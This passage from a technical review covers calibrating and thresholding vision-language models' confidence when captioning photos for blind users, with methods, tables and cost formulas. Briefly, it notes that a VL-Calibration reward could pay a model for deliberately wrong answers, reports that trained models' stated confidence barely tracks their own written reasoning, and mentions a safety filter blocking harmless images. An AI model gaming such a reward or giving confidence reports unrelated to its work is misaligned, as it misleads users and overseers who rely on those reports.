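Both models are versions of Qwen2.5-VL. Asking about the image first gave the lowest ECE, but the models remained badly overconfident. Each model's average stated confidence, again estimated as accuracy plus ECE, fell by only about 3 percentage points. For the larger model, half of the drop in ECE came from higher accuracy. Xuan and colleagues don't report AUROC, so it is unclear whether the new prompt would help a system choose which answers to withhold.

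### Training on partly hidden objects

With access to the weights, a team can teach the model to state lower confidence when it can't see well. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Object-Level Verbalized Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language Models via Semantic Perturbation*, do this by adding noise only to the object in question. Their procedure is:

1. A small language model picks out the object named in a question and answer, such as a steak.
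2. One vision model finds a box around the object, and another traces its outline.
3. A program chooses a target confidence between 0% and 100% and adds noise inside the outline. The lower the target, the stronger the noise.
4. The VLM learns to state the target when asked how certain it is about the answer.
5. A further round of training teaches it to prefer the target *c* to the opposite value, 100% − *c*.

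The confidence targets are the weak point, because the researchers choose them instead of measuring how often the model is right. At half the maximum noise, the target is 50%, whether the model would recognise the object nine times out of ten or never. At full noise, the target is 0%, although a guess at a yes-or-no question is right about half the time.

The tests asked whether objects were present (POPE) and about their attributes (AMBER). These are the ECE values on POPE's adversarial questions and AMBER's attribute questions:

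| Model | POPE before | POPE after | AMBER before | AMBER after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL | 0.548 | 0.441 | 0.473 | 0.416 |
| Qwen2-VL | 0.477 | 0.395 | 0.469 | 0.395 |
| InternVL2 | 0.185 | 0.129 | 0.250 | 0.225 |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 0.379 | 0.240 | 0.395 | 0.288 |

Every value improved, but the two Qwen models stayed near 0.4. On the AMBER attribute questions, Qwen-VL's Brier score fell from 0.473 to 0.278, which is still worse than the 0.25 it would get by stating 50% confidence on every question.

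When Zhao and colleagues spread the noise over the whole image, Qwen2-VL's calibration did not improve. They conclude that the noise has to affect the object the question is about. Yu and colleagues also trained on distorted copies, but they taught their captioner to keep its word probabilities the same, which is nearly the opposite of what Zhao and colleagues taught Qwen2-VL.

### Rewarding honest confidence

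Reinforcement learning avoids invented targets. The model writes several answers to each question, a program gives each one a reward, and training makes the answers with above-average rewards more likely. If the reward depends only on correctness, the model gains nothing by stating a sensible confidence. RLCR, a method that other researchers developed for text-only models, adds a Brier penalty:

reward = y − (c − y)²

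Here *y* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *c* is the stated confidence. If the answer has a probability *p* of being correct, the average penalty splits into the same two terms as the Brier score of a group of outputs:

(c − p)² + p(1 − p).

Only the first term depends on *c*, and it is smallest when c = p. The model therefore gets the highest average reward by stating the true probability. A scoring rule with this property is called proper.

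Not every sensible-looking penalty is proper. Take an answer with a 70% chance of being correct:

| Stated confidence | Average squared penalty | Average penalty of \|c − y\| |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

With the absolute difference, claiming certainty costs less than being honest, so training would produce overconfidence.

A proper scoring rule gives a model its best expected score when it reports its actual confidence, but the rule can't supply knowledge the model lacks. A model that can't distinguish its good answers from its bad ones scores best by stating its average accuracy every time. The reward also applies only to the training questions, so if none of the training images are dark, it doesn't teach the model what confidence to state on dark ones.

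### Separate confidence for seeing and reasoning

Xiao and colleagues extended this approach to VLMs in April 2026 with VL-Calibration. The model first describes the image, then reasons and answers, and finally states two scores from 0 to 10, one for what it saw and one for its reasoning. After converting both to the range 0 to 1, the system combines them using the harmonic mean:

confidence = 2 × visual × reasoning ÷ (visual + reasoning)

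The harmonic mean stays low if either confidence is low. For example, a visual confidence of 0.2 and a reasoning confidence of 0.9 have a harmonic mean of 0.33, while their ordinary average is 0.55.

The Brier penalty on the combined confidence needs only the correct answer to the question. A penalty on visual confidence would also need to know whether the description was right, and the training data had no such labels. Paying Gemini-3-Pro to judge the descriptions would have cost about $43,200 per training run. VL-Calibration uses a substitute computed from the model itself:

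1. Hide a random 80% of the image and measure how much the probabilities of the description's words change.
2. Compute the entropy of the word probabilities with the full image.
3. Take the logarithm of the change minus the logarithm of the entropy, so that a description scores high when it depends on the image and its words are nearly certain.
4. Convert the result to a number between 0 and 1 by comparing it with the other answers in the same training batch, and penalise the squared difference between that number and the stated visual confidence.

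To check the substitute, Xiao and colleagues had the untrained Qwen3-VL-4B write 1,500 detailed captions and used Gemini-3-Pro to judge which were correct. The substitute had an AUROC of 0.746, so it ranks captions fairly well. But it isn't a probability of being right, because the targets in a batch average about 0.5 whether most of the descriptions are correct or most are wrong. Like the blank-image test, it gives a high score to a dose that the model misreads with certainty.

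When the answer is wrong, training also increases the penalty by up to 10% for words in the description that score low on this measure.

The training set had 12,000 visual reasoning questions, and the model wrote eight answers to each. Training took about 240 hours of computing on an Nvidia H200 processor for the 4-billion-parameter model and 450 hours for the 8-billion-parameter one. These are the averages over 13 test sets, mostly of mathematics and science questions. The middle row for each model is the strongest competing method, which was RLCR:

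| Model and training | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B, untrained | 0.516 | 0.524 | 0.421 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, RLCR | 0.704 | 0.694 | 0.167 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, VL-Calibration | 0.727 | 0.763 | 0.098 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, untrained | 0.610 | 0.553 | 0.401 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, RLCR | 0.731 | 0.670 | 0.171 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, VL-Calibration | 0.761 | 0.764 | 0.071 |

The comparison with the untrained models exaggerates the change in confidence because training also made the answers much more accurate. If the 4-billion-parameter model had kept its average confidence of about 94%, its ECE would still have fallen to about 0.21. The comparison with RLCR is fairer because accuracy is similar. VL-Calibration lowered ECE more than RLCR did and, unlike temperature scaling, also improved the ranking of answers by confidence.

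For the 4-billion-parameter model, the improvement came from the visual target and the extra penalty on uncertain words, rather than from asking for two scores. With two scores but no target for the visual one, ECE was 0.164, about the same as with RLCR. Adding the visual target lowered it to 0.121, and adding the penalty lowered it to 0.098.

The results were weaker on some hard questions. On MMMU-Pro, the smaller model had an ECE of 0.335, almost the same as RLCR's 0.340. Xiao and colleagues examined confident wrong answers by hand and found that most came from misperceiving the image.

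VL-Calibration gives the Brier penalty twice the weight of correctness, which can reward deliberately wrong answers. Leaving aside the visual term, a model that has a 30% chance of being right and states 30% confidence gets an average reward of 0.3 − 2 × 0.21 = −0.12. If it instead gives an answer certain to be wrong and states 0% confidence, it gets 0. Accuracy rose in the experiments, so the models don't seem to have exploited this much, but teams that copy the reward can remove this incentive by weighting the penalty no more heavily than correctness.

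### Does the confidence depend on what the model wrote?

A model could learn which kinds of question it usually gets right and state a suitable confidence score without checking its answer. In September 2026, *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (Yang, Han and colleagues) tested the same Qwen3-VL models for this before and after VL-Calibration.

In one test, Yang and colleagues replaced the description, the reasoning or the answer with a different version and compared the probabilities of the possible confidence scores. When they replaced the description, these probabilities barely changed in about 40% of cases for the untrained 4-billion-parameter model and in 82–90% for the trained one. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the trained model because that model states two scores and they averaged the change over both, although a new description might reasonably affect only the visual score.

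They also looked at places where the model wrote "wait" or "let me recheck". Such phrases appeared in 57% of the trained model's answers, and its confidence showed no consistent drop after them. Two further tests produced a single number each:

| Difference in average confidence | 4B untrained | 4B trained | 8B untrained | 8B trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own text visible, minus own text hidden | 0.043 | −0.012 | 0.079 | −0.018 |
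| Correct text, minus text with a planted error | 0.059 | 0.053 | 0.084 | 0.065 |

Hiding everything the trained models had written raised their confidence very slightly. Inserting an error lowered it by only 5 to 7 percentage points.

The improvement in ECE and AUROC still holds for similar questions despite these findings, because both measures compare confidence with the correctness of answers, regardless of how the model produces its confidence scores. The ECE and AUROC values that Yang and colleagues print don't independently confirm the improvement, since they match the original ones digit for digit.

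The tests also don't show that the confidence is independent of the image. With the text hidden, the model still had the photograph and the question, and a good estimate based on those alone would score zero in the first row. When Xiao and colleagues removed the images from one set of mathematics questions, the trained model's average confidence fell from 0.834 to 0.218, while the untrained model's fell only from 0.926 to 0.698. The planted errors are ambiguous too, because a mistake in the description or reasoning left the final answer correct. Only a planted wrong answer clearly should lower confidence in the answer.

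The findings do undermine the use of visual confidence to check a particular description, which is what a captioning system needs. If the model writes "200 mg" one time and "100 mg" another, with a visual confidence of 0.9 both times, the score is little help in judging whether either dose is correct. A confidence score based on the type of question may also fail when users' photographs get worse but their questions stay the same.

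A team can test this on its own system by changing either one fact in a correct caption or the photograph itself, then checking whether the confidence falls. *Separating Capability from Confidence* proposes a measure based on the second approach, replacing the visual evidence for an answer while keeping the answer fixed. *Linking Perception, Confidence and Accuracy in MLLMs*, from March 2026, applies the same idea to training by rewarding confidence that follows what the model can perceive.

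### Choosing a correction

The team should first check the AUROC within each group of images that matters. If it is close to 0.5, no conversion will help the system find its errors, and the team should try another source of confidence before trying to correct this one.

If the AUROC is good and the calibration images resemble those in use, temperature or Platt scaling is the best starting point. Both work with any service that provides a numerical score, including a confidence stated in the model's output. Platt scaling is preferable when confidence is above 0.5 but accuracy is below 0.5. Isotonic regression makes sense with several thousand labelled claims, or with scores that take only a few values, such as agreement among ten samples. Temperature and Platt scaling need such agreement scores capped below 1, because full agreement has infinite log-odds.

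The 40 to 50 images that were enough for CLIP are too few for a very accurate captioner, because 50 claims at 99% accuracy contain only half an error on average. Without any labels, a team can still ask about the image first, but it cannot tell how far to trust the resulting number.

Training is worth considering when the team has the model's weights, thousands of questions with known answers, and a ranking problem that conversion can't solve. VL-Calibration is the strongest of the methods described here, but its main tests used short answers to reasoning questions, not captions or photographs taken by blind people. A team should add degraded images to both the training and the tests. *Ranking-Aware Calibration for Reliable Multimodal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests its trained models at five levels of corruption. However, it uses the ImageNet-C levels, which were too mild for fog in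 Fauzan and Surya's experiment.

If users may send photographs worse than any in the calibration set, the system also needs a quality check that can reject an image regardless of the model's confidence. The team should refit any conversion after changing the model, the prompt or the compression, because each of these can change the scores even when accuracy stays the same.

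## Choosing when to withhold a caption

How confident a model should be before it shows a caption depends on how much a wrong caption would harm the user and what the user loses by getting none. Even a well-calibrated confidence score is not enough on its own to set this threshold.

### From costs to a threshold

Let *H* be the cost of a wrong caption and *A* the cost of withholding one, with a correct caption costing nothing. If the confidence *c* is calibrated, showing the caption costs (1 − c)H on average. Showing it is cheaper than withholding it when

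(1 − c)H < A, or c > 1 − A/H.

The threshold depends only on the ratio of H to A. If a wrong caption is 50 times as bad as no caption (H = 50, A = 1), the threshold is 0.98. If it is five times as bad, the threshold is 0.80. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) credits this kind of rule to Chow, who derived it in 1970.

The formula relies on calibration at the threshold itself, and high thresholds leave little room for error. An operator who chooses 0.98 expects 2% of the captions at that confidence to be wrong. The actual figure depends on their true accuracy:

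| True accuracy at 0.98 | Overconfidence | Error rate | Multiple of the expected 2% | Average cost of showing a caption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | none | 2% | 1 | 1.0 |
| 97% | 1 point | 3% | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 96% | 2 points | 4% | 2 | 2.0 |
| 94% | 4 points | 6% | 3 | 3.0 |
| 90% | 8 points | 10% | 5 | 5.0 |

The penalty for withholding is always 1, so in every row but the first, the system shows captions it should withhold. Two points of overconfidence double the error rate, and four points triple it. At a threshold of 0.80, two points would raise the error rate only from 20% to 22%.

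### Error against answer rate

Choosing which outputs to withhold is known as selective prediction. Its literature calls the answer rate "coverage" and the error rate among the answers given "risk". To see the trade-off between them, a team sorts its labelled captions by confidence, lowers the threshold step by step, and plots the error rate against the answer rate. Here are four points from such a curve for 1,000 invented captions, with the total cost when A = 1:

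| Threshold | Answer rate | Wrong captions shown | Error rate | Total cost, H = 50 | Total cost, H = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 30% | 2 | 0.7% | 800 | 710 |
| 0.95 | 60% | 15 | 2.5% | 1,150 | 475 |
| 0.80 | 80% | 40 | 5.0% | 2,200 | 400 |
| none | 100% | 120 | 12.0% | 6,000 | 600 |

Each row is a possible operating point. With H = 5, the formula's threshold of 0.80 gives the lowest total loss of the four. With H = 50, a threshold of 0.95 is worse than having no captioning system, because its total loss is higher than the 1,000 that would result from withholding all 1,000 captions.

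The error rate on the curve is an average over all the captions shown, and the last ones added have a higher error rate than that average. Lowering the threshold from 0.99 to 0.95 adds 300 captions, of which 13 (4.3%) are wrong, compared with an average of 2.5% for all captions shown at 0.95. An operator who accepts "at most 2.5% errors" may therefore be showing many captions that do more harm than good.

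The curve depends only on how the scores rank the captions. Whitehead, Petryk and colleagues (2022) point out in *Reliable Visual Question Answering* that temperature scaling leaves it unchanged. Choosing a threshold from a measured curve therefore doesn't require calibrated scores, but using the cost formula does.

### Selective visual question answering

Whitehead and colleagues brought selective prediction to questions about images. They tested four models of that period on 106,000 questions from VQA v2, a standard set about everyday photographs. The best, CLIP-ViL, had an accuracy of 70%. The table shows the share of questions it could answer within each error limit:

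| Highest error rate allowed | Model's own probability | Learned selector | Perfect selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6.8% | 15.7% | 65.7% |
| 5% | 34.1% | 37.9% | 71.9% |
| 10% | 54.0% | 55.8% | 77.8% |
| 20% | 82.3% | 82.7% | 87.5% |

The selector was a small network that took the model's internal representations of the image, question and answer as input and predicted how correct the answer was. It helped most at the strictest error limit but still fell far short of perfect selection. More accurate models did not always answer more questions within an error limit. Using its own probabilities, ViLBERT could answer 7.5% of questions at 1% error, slightly more than CLIP-ViL, although ViLBERT was 2.5 percentage points less accurate overall.

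Whitehead and colleagues also scored the models by cost. A correct answer earns up to 1 point, a wrong one loses a penalty, and an abstention earns 0. In the terms of the formula, an abstention gives up 1 point, so A = 1, and H is 1 plus the penalty. These are CLIP-ViL's average scores per 100 questions, with thresholds chosen on separate data:

| Penalty | Threshold from the formula | Score, always answering | Score with selector | Answer rate with selector |
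|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 47.7 | 55.5 | 79% |
| 10 | 0.91 | −153.3 | 25.9 | 40% |
| 100 | 0.99 | −2,162.8 | 8.0 | 11% |

A perfect selector would score 70.0 in every row, matching the model's 70% accuracy. When errors are heavily penalized, the actual selector loses most of that score because it can't reliably separate right answers from wrong ones.

### Results for recent models

*SIEVES* repeated the test with two commercial models, o3 and Gemini-3-Pro. Each model must crop the part of the image that supports its answer. A separate selector then scores whether the answer is correct, whether the crop shows the right area, and whether the answer fits the crop. In one VizWiz example, the question was about a label in the foreground but o3 cropped a can in the background, so the system abstained.

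The selector learned only from the answers of Pixel-Reasoner, a smaller open model, and needs no access to the commercial models' probabilities. The answer rates were:

| Highest error rate allowed | o3, HR-Bench-8k | Gemini-3-Pro, HR-Bench-8k | o3, VizWiz | Gemini-3-Pro, VizWiz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.2% | 14.4% | 0.2% | 0% |
| 5% | 22.2% | 50.9% | 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 51.5% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
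| 20% | 100% | 100% | 11.7% | 8.1% |
| 30% | 100% | 100% | 40.5% | 29.2% |

HR-Bench-8k consists of questions about high-resolution photographs, and Gemini-3-Pro got 90% of them right. Even so, keeping errors to 1% meant withholding 86% of its answers. On blind people's photographs, neither model could answer more than a negligible share of the questions at 10% error. (o3's rate on VizWiz falls from 0.2% to 0% as the limit loosens because the tests use a separately chosen version of the selector for each limit.)

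In these results, Pixel-Reasoner's own answer rate on VizWiz is 7.6% at an error limit of 20%, well below the 25.9% in the earlier VizWiz table. Its accuracy is also lower, at 38% rather than about 50%, so the two sets of figures are not comparable.

A strict limit on the error rate is hard to meet because if one answer near the top of the ranking is wrong, 99 others must be correct to bring the rate down to 1%.

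The curves assume that someone picks the best threshold after seeing the test results. In a more realistic test, *SIEVES* fixed the threshold on one set of questions and applied it to others, with a penalty of 2 for each wrong answer. On VizWiz, o3 scored 6.3 per 100 questions, compared with 1.9 when the selector judged only correctness. o3's accuracy was 46.9%, so answering every question would have scored about −59.

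For captions specifically, Sarkar, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Data to Say No*, built a selector that needs no training:

1. A separate image-text network finds captions of similar photographs in a large collection.
2. The program averages their embeddings to estimate what a good caption would look like.
3. It compares the new caption with that average, and also compares altered versions in which other nouns replace the original ones.
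4. The score is high if the new caption fits much better than the altered ones.

Sarkar and colleagues measured the average error rate over all answer rates (the area under the curve of error against answer rate). For Qwen-2.5-VL's captions of MSCOCO images, the average was 0.066, compared with 0.102 for a simple similarity between image and caption. For InternVL-3.5, it was 0.068, compared with 0.106.

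The area under the curve gives equal weight to all answer rates, so it gives little information about the strict end. The labels also came from word overlap with human captions, which can miss a wrong denomination or dose. The method probably has the same weakness, because captions of similar photographs can suggest that a bottle holds pills instead of seasoning but don't show the dose printed on this particular bottle.

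### Alternatives to silence

When a system has low confidence in a caption, it can withhold the caption, remove the doubtful claim, describe the object more vaguely, request another photograph or pass the image to a person. In the formula, *A* is the loss from the best option of these that is available, so a smaller *A* justifies a higher threshold.

**Dropping a claim** keeps the rest of the caption. *Look Again Before You Abstain* (2026) scores each claim separately and keeps only those above a threshold. "A white bottle of aspirin, 100 mg, on a kitchen counter" might lose only the dose. But a user who hears the shortened caption can't tell whether the label has no dose or the system couldn't read it.

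Garg and colleagues surveyed 86 blind and low-vision people, and the error they reported most often in product captions was missing information, such as brand names and ingredients. Leaving out details without saying so would add to that problem. It is better for a caption to say that the label lists a dose but the system can't read it reliably.

A vaguer description is more likely to be true. Suppose a calibrated system assigns a probability of 0.70 to aspirin, 0.25 to another painkiller, 0.04 to some other medicine and 0.01 to something else. With a threshold of 0.98, "aspirin" (0.70) and "a painkiller" (0.95) fail, but "a medicine" (0.99) passes. That caption is enough for someone sorting medicines from groceries, but not for someone about to take a tablet.

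Users can often get the information they need by sending another photograph. *Say It My Way* (2026) reports a diary study in which 11 blind people recorded 363 interactions with Be My AI. When the information they needed was missing from the first photograph or unreadable, sending more photographs resolved 66% of the cases. Packaging often caused trouble. One participant tried many angles and distances to photograph a bottle but never got a clear picture, and another gave up after three photographs of a razor box failed to capture the instructions.

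The formula can include this option. Suppose a new photograph carries a penalty of 0.2 for effort and gives the right answer 66% of the time. Otherwise the user is left without an answer, which carries a penalty of 1. Then A = 0.2 + 0.34 × 1 = 0.54, and with H = 50 the threshold rises from 0.98 to 0.989. After several failed attempts, another photograph is probably less likely to succeed, so asking again makes less sense.

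A person can read many labels that a model can't, and half of the respondents in the survey by Garg and colleagues already used remote sighted helpers to identify products at least weekly. However, more than half preferred AI alone when personal privacy mattered most, so a system should ask users before sending their photographs to anyone. The workload can also be large. If a service answered only as often as Gemini-3-Pro can while keeping its error rate at 1% on HR-Bench-8k, it would pass about 856 of 1,000 daily questions to people.

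### Checking the photograph first

A confidence threshold can't stop an error if the model's confidence stays high. In Ferdous's severe darkness test, for example, accuracy fell to 22% while confidence barely changed. A program that measures brightness doesn't depend on the model's confidence, so it can reject a dark photograph before the model produces a plausible answer.

Suppose users send 10,000 photographs, of which 500 are very dark. The model is right on 99% of the clear ones and 22% of the dark ones, and all its answers pass the confidence threshold. Now add a check that rejects 90% of the dark photographs and, by mistake, 2% of the clear ones:

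| | Answers given | Wrong answers | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence threshold only | 10,000 | 485 | 4.9% |
| With the quality check | 9,360 | 132 | 1.4% |

The check removes nearly three quarters of the errors but only 6% of the answers. It can also show the user how to fix the problem, such as by turning on a light, whereas a low confidence score doesn't identify the problem.

Leaving the decision to the model is less reliable. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) tested three leading VLMs on 2,079 samples, including questions altered to make them unanswerable. With ordinary prompts, the models rarely abstained, and even simple confidence rules did better. The models tended to abstain when the image or text was missing, but tried to answer when the evidence was degraded or contradictory. Refusals can also have unrelated causes. Borszukovszki and colleagues recorded eight cases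 in which Gemini's safety filter blocked a harmless image, probably because heavy distortion made it look explicit.

The limits of a quality check should be based on the model's measured accuracy at each level of brightness, blur or rotation, because the flaws that cause errors differ between people and models. The quality check also can't replace the confidence threshold, because a sharp, well-lit photograph may still not show the dose.

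### Harmless and dangerous errors

The earlier example of groceries and medicines showed that a system can be calibrated overall regardless of which claims it gets wrong, but the harm can differ enormously. Suppose 20 of 1,000 claims with a confidence of 0.98 are wrong, and we score the harm of a wrong rug colour as 2 and that of a wrong medicine as 1,000. The total harm is 40 if all the errors are about rug colours and 20,000 if they are all about medicines.

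The cost formula handles this by giving each kind of claim its own threshold. With A = 1 and these invented costs, the thresholds are:

| Claim | Cost of an error | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Colour of a rug | 2 | 0.50 |
| Value of a banknote | 20 | 0.95 |
| Name of a medicine | 1,000 | 0.999 |

A single threshold would either withhold most of the harmless details or let through dangerous mistakes.

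Sorting errors by type doesn't measure their harm. *VIABLE* (2026), a test of VLMs that judge answers given to blind users, lists 11 types of failure. One type covers any wrong object or attribute, so it can include both a wrong rug colour and a wrong medicine. Separate types cover advice that creates a physical risk and definite answers about blurred images. The judging model also ranks up to two failures in each answer by severity, but a ranking within one answer doesn't measure how much harm each failure does, which is needed to set a threshold for withholding captions.

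A mistake is also more dangerous when it is believable or hard to check, because the user is less likely to notice it. In the diary study, Be My AI gave "February 2024" as the expiry date on a bag of salad, and the participant knew it couldn't be that old. A few participants accepted wrong readings of microwave panels and washing machine knobs, which were harder to check.

The system must also base the threshold on what the object might be, as well as what the caption calls it. If a model describes pills as "a bottle of seasoning", a program that relies on the caption alone would apply the threshold for groceries. It is safer to apply the medicine threshold whenever repeated samples, the model's answer to a direct question or the shape of the container suggests the object could be a medicine.

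### How much testing a high threshold needs

A claim that 99% of the captions above a threshold are correct needs more test data than it may seem. If the true error rate is *e*, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* independent captions is (1 − e)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the 95% upper bound on the error rate:

e ≈ 3/n.

So 300 captions without an error support an accuracy of at least 99%, and 3,000 support 99.9%. Any errors raise the number needed:

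| Errors found | Captions needed for 99% | Captions needed for 99.9% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 3,000 |
| 1 | about 475 | about 4,750 |
| 2 | about 630 | about 6,300 |

A system with a true accuracy of 99% has only a 5% chance of producing 300 captions without an error. At 99.9%, the chance is 74%. A system therefore has to be considerably more accurate than claimed to pass the test reliably.

Only captions above the threshold count. If 14.4% of captions pass, as with Gemini-3-Pro's answers at 1% error, collecting 300 passing captions takes about 2,100 photographs, and collecting 3,000 takes about 21,000. At the two dollars per caption that Wang and colleagues paid, checking 300 captions would cost about $600, and checking 3,000 would cost about $6,000.

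The test captions must also be independent and resemble those the model will produce in use. Ten photographs of the same bottle provide little more evidence than one, and 3,000 daylight photographs don't support a claim about photographs taken in the dark. The team must fix the threshold before looking at the test captions, unless it uses a statistical method that allows for the choice. The test measures the average error rate above the threshold, and captions just above it may have a higher error rate.

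Each high-risk category needs its own test. For the medicine threshold of 0.999, the test requires 3,000 captions of different medicines, all scored above the threshold and all correct. A team that can't collect them has no measured basis for the threshold, and its system should withhold the medicine's name however confident the model is.

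## Bounding the error rate with conformal methods

A team usually chooses a threshold by trying many on labelled captions. The error rate at the chosen threshold then looks lower than it is, because some thresholds do well on those captions by luck. Conformal methods also choose the threshold from labelled captions, but they bound the future error rate in a way that allows for this luck. The bound holds for any confidence score, calibrated or not. If the score separates true claims from false ones poorly, the system has to withhold more claims to meet the bound.

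### Choosing the threshold

Conformal risk control is the conformal method that bounds an average error rate. Atabuzzaman and colleagues apply it to image descriptions in IntroConformal, which works as follows:

1. The VLM describes each image in a calibration set, and a language model splits each description into claims.
2. The system gives every claim a confidence score, in most of the tests below the VLM's probability of "Yes".
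3. People or a stronger model label each claim as true or false.
4. For each candidate threshold, a program removes the claims that score below it and computes the share of false claims among those left in each description. If no claims are left, the share counts as 0.
5. The program averages these shares over all the images and adds a margin, in case the calibration images were unusually easy.
6. It chooses the lowest threshold at which the average plus the margin is no higher than the target.
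7. In use, the system splits and scores each new description in the same way and keeps only the claims that reach the threshold.

For LLaVA-1.5 on MSCOCO photographs, the chosen threshold was 0.940. The table shows its effect on the description of a pizza:

| Claim | Score | Label | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is a dining table with a white plate holding a pizza | 0.967 | true | kept |
| The pizza is topped with olives | 0.943 | true | kept |
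| There is a wine glass on the table | 0.927 | true | removed |
| The setting is cozy and inviting | 0.827 | true | removed |
| There are a few cups on the table | 0.696 | false | removed |
| A person is partly visible in the background | 0.385 | false | removed |

The threshold of 0.940 is the point on LLaVA-1.5's own scale at which the calibration error was low enough, and another model would need a different one. Claims that score just above 0.940 aren't necessarily 94% likely to be true.

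The surviving claims must also be recombined into a readable caption. In an earlier method, described below, a language model does this with instructions to reuse the original words and add no new claims. The bound applies to the claims before they are recombined, so it doesn't cover anything the language model adds.

### What the guarantee says

Let *r* be the share of false claims among those kept in one description, or 0 if the system withholds the whole description. Let *R* be the average of *r* over all future images. The guarantee has the form

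P(R ≤ target) ≥ 1 − δ,

where δ is the failure probability. *R* is an average over images, so it says nothing about any one caption. The probability P refers to the random choice of calibration images. With δ = 10%, up to one calibration set in ten could lead to a threshold that misses the target, and a team can't tell from its own set whether it was unlucky.

The guarantee assumes that calibration images and future images are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of the combined images is equally likely. Images drawn at random from the same stream of user photographs meet this condition, but it fails if the calibration images are clean photographs from a public dataset and the future ones are blurred phone photographs. IntroConformal's margin also requires the calibration images to be independent of each other.

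### How large the margin is

The margin comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of *n* independent values between 0 and 1 is likely to fall below its true value:

margin = √(ln(1/δ) ÷ 2n)

With 400 calibration images and δ = 10%, the margin is 0.054, so the error rate on those images must be 0.046 or less to guarantee an error rate of at most 0.10.

That calculation is valid for one threshold fixed in advance. IntroConformal tries every distinct score in the calibration set, which could be as many as 20,000 thresholds (400 images with up to 50 claims each). With so many candidates, some will probably look much better than they are. The standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides δ by the number of candidates, which raises the margin to 0.124.

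The margin of 0.124 exceeds 0.10, so with 400 images and 20,000 candidates no threshold could guarantee an error rate of at most 0.10, even if it let through no errors. Atabuzzaman and colleagues choose the threshold with the smaller margin anyway, but state a weaker guarantee of 0.046 + 0.124 = 0.170. They describe it as a demonstration, not a recommended setting for real use.

A team can do better by trying fewer thresholds or labelling more images. The same formula gives these limits for a target of 0.10:

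| Calibration images | Thresholds tried | Margin | Highest calibration error allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 1 | 0.054 | 0.046 |
| 400 | 10 | 0.076 | 0.024 |
| 400 | 100 | 0.093 | 0.007 |
| 400 | 20,000 | 0.124 | none possible |
| 2,000 | 100 | 0.042 | 0.058 |
| 2,000 | 100,000 | 0.059 | 0.041 |

The team has to pick its 10 or 100 thresholds before looking at the labels. Otherwise it has in effect tried more of them.

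A very small calibration set can make the error rate look misleadingly low. With fewer than 116 images, even the margin for a single threshold is above 0.10, so the rule can only withhold everything, which makes the error zero. Atabuzzaman and colleagues tested sets as small as 50 images. They attribute LLaVA-1.5's near-zero error with small sets, on descriptions of birds, cars and dogs, to a strong confidence score. But their formula leaves no usable threshold with 50 or 100 images, so the system more likely withheld nearly all its descriptions.

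### An earlier method with a different promise

ConfLVLM, IntroConformal's predecessor, bounds the share of descriptions that contain too much error. In *Towards Statistical Factuality Guarantee for Large Vision-Language Models*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2025) scored each claim by how well it matched the image according to CLIP, or by the VLM's token probabilities. In the strictest version, a description fails if any of its remaining claims is false.

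The threshold comes from a ranking. For each of 400 calibration images, a program finds the lowest threshold that would remove every false claim in the description. It sorts these 400 numbers from lowest to highest and uses the 361st. If a new image is exchangeable with the calibration images, the threshold it needs is equally likely to take any of the 401 places in the combined ranking. The chance that it is among the first 361 is

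361 ÷ 401 = 90.02%,

and in all those cases the chosen threshold removes every false claim.

This argument requires no extra margin, partly because its 90% is an average over calibration sets as well as images, so the figure can be somewhat lower for a particular calibration set. It also relies on the fact that removing a claim never adds a false one. But the share of false claims, which IntroConformal bounds, can rise when claims are removed. If a description has three true claims and one false one, and the false one has the highest score, raising the threshold until only that claim remains increases the share from 25% to 100%. Because a higher threshold is not always safer, IntroConformal has to check each candidate threshold separately, which requires the wider margin.

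ConfLVLM can also tolerate some error. In the tests on everyday photographs, an invented or misidentified object adds 3 points to a description's error total, any other error adds 1, and the user sets the maximum total. With a limit of 2, a description can include a wrong number but not an invented object. A caption that calls a one-dollar bill a twenty could therefore pass, as could one that gives a wrong dose. Li and colleagues gave wrong amounts and dates on invoices the highest penalty, 3, and a team describing medicines would need to do the same for doses.

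With loose settings, the method can guarantee very little. When the limit was 2 points and 30% of descriptions were allowed to exceed it, ConfLVLM removed nothing from GPT-4o-mini's descriptions because they already met the requirement, even though 49% of them contained an error.

### Comparing the two on LLaVA-1.5

Both studies tested LLaVA-1.5 on the same 500 MSCOCO images, using 400 for calibration and 100 for testing. IntroConformal's reported error was 0.054 with 25% of descriptions withheld, and ConfLVLM's was 0.102 with 57% withheld. Atabuzzaman and colleagues list the two errors in the same column, but they measure different things:

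| | ConfLVLM | IntroConformal |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity reported as error | share of descriptions with any false claim | average share of false claims per description |
| Reported error | 0.102 | 0.054 |
| Descriptions withheld | 57% | 25% |
| Same error, among descriptions given | 0.237 | 0.072 |
| All remaining claims true, counting withheld descriptions | 90% | 91% |
| Descriptions given that contain a false claim | 24% | about 12% |

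ConfLVLM reduced the share of LLaVA-1.5's descriptions with at least one false claim from 87.8% to 10.0%. The paper's abstract adds to the confusion by calling this "the error rate of claims", though only about a third of LLaVA-1.5's individual claims were false.

The last two rows allow a fairer comparison. The methods score almost the same when withheld descriptions count as correct, with 91% for IntroConformal and 90% for ConfLVLM. But IntroConformal withholds far fewer descriptions, so its errors are spread over more released ones, and each is about half as likely to contain a false claim. Its 12% error rate among released descriptions is 9 ÷ 75, which assumes that both methods' scores count withheld descriptions in the same way. This estimate is also imprecise, since 9 errors in 100 images are compatible with a true rate between about 4% and 16%.

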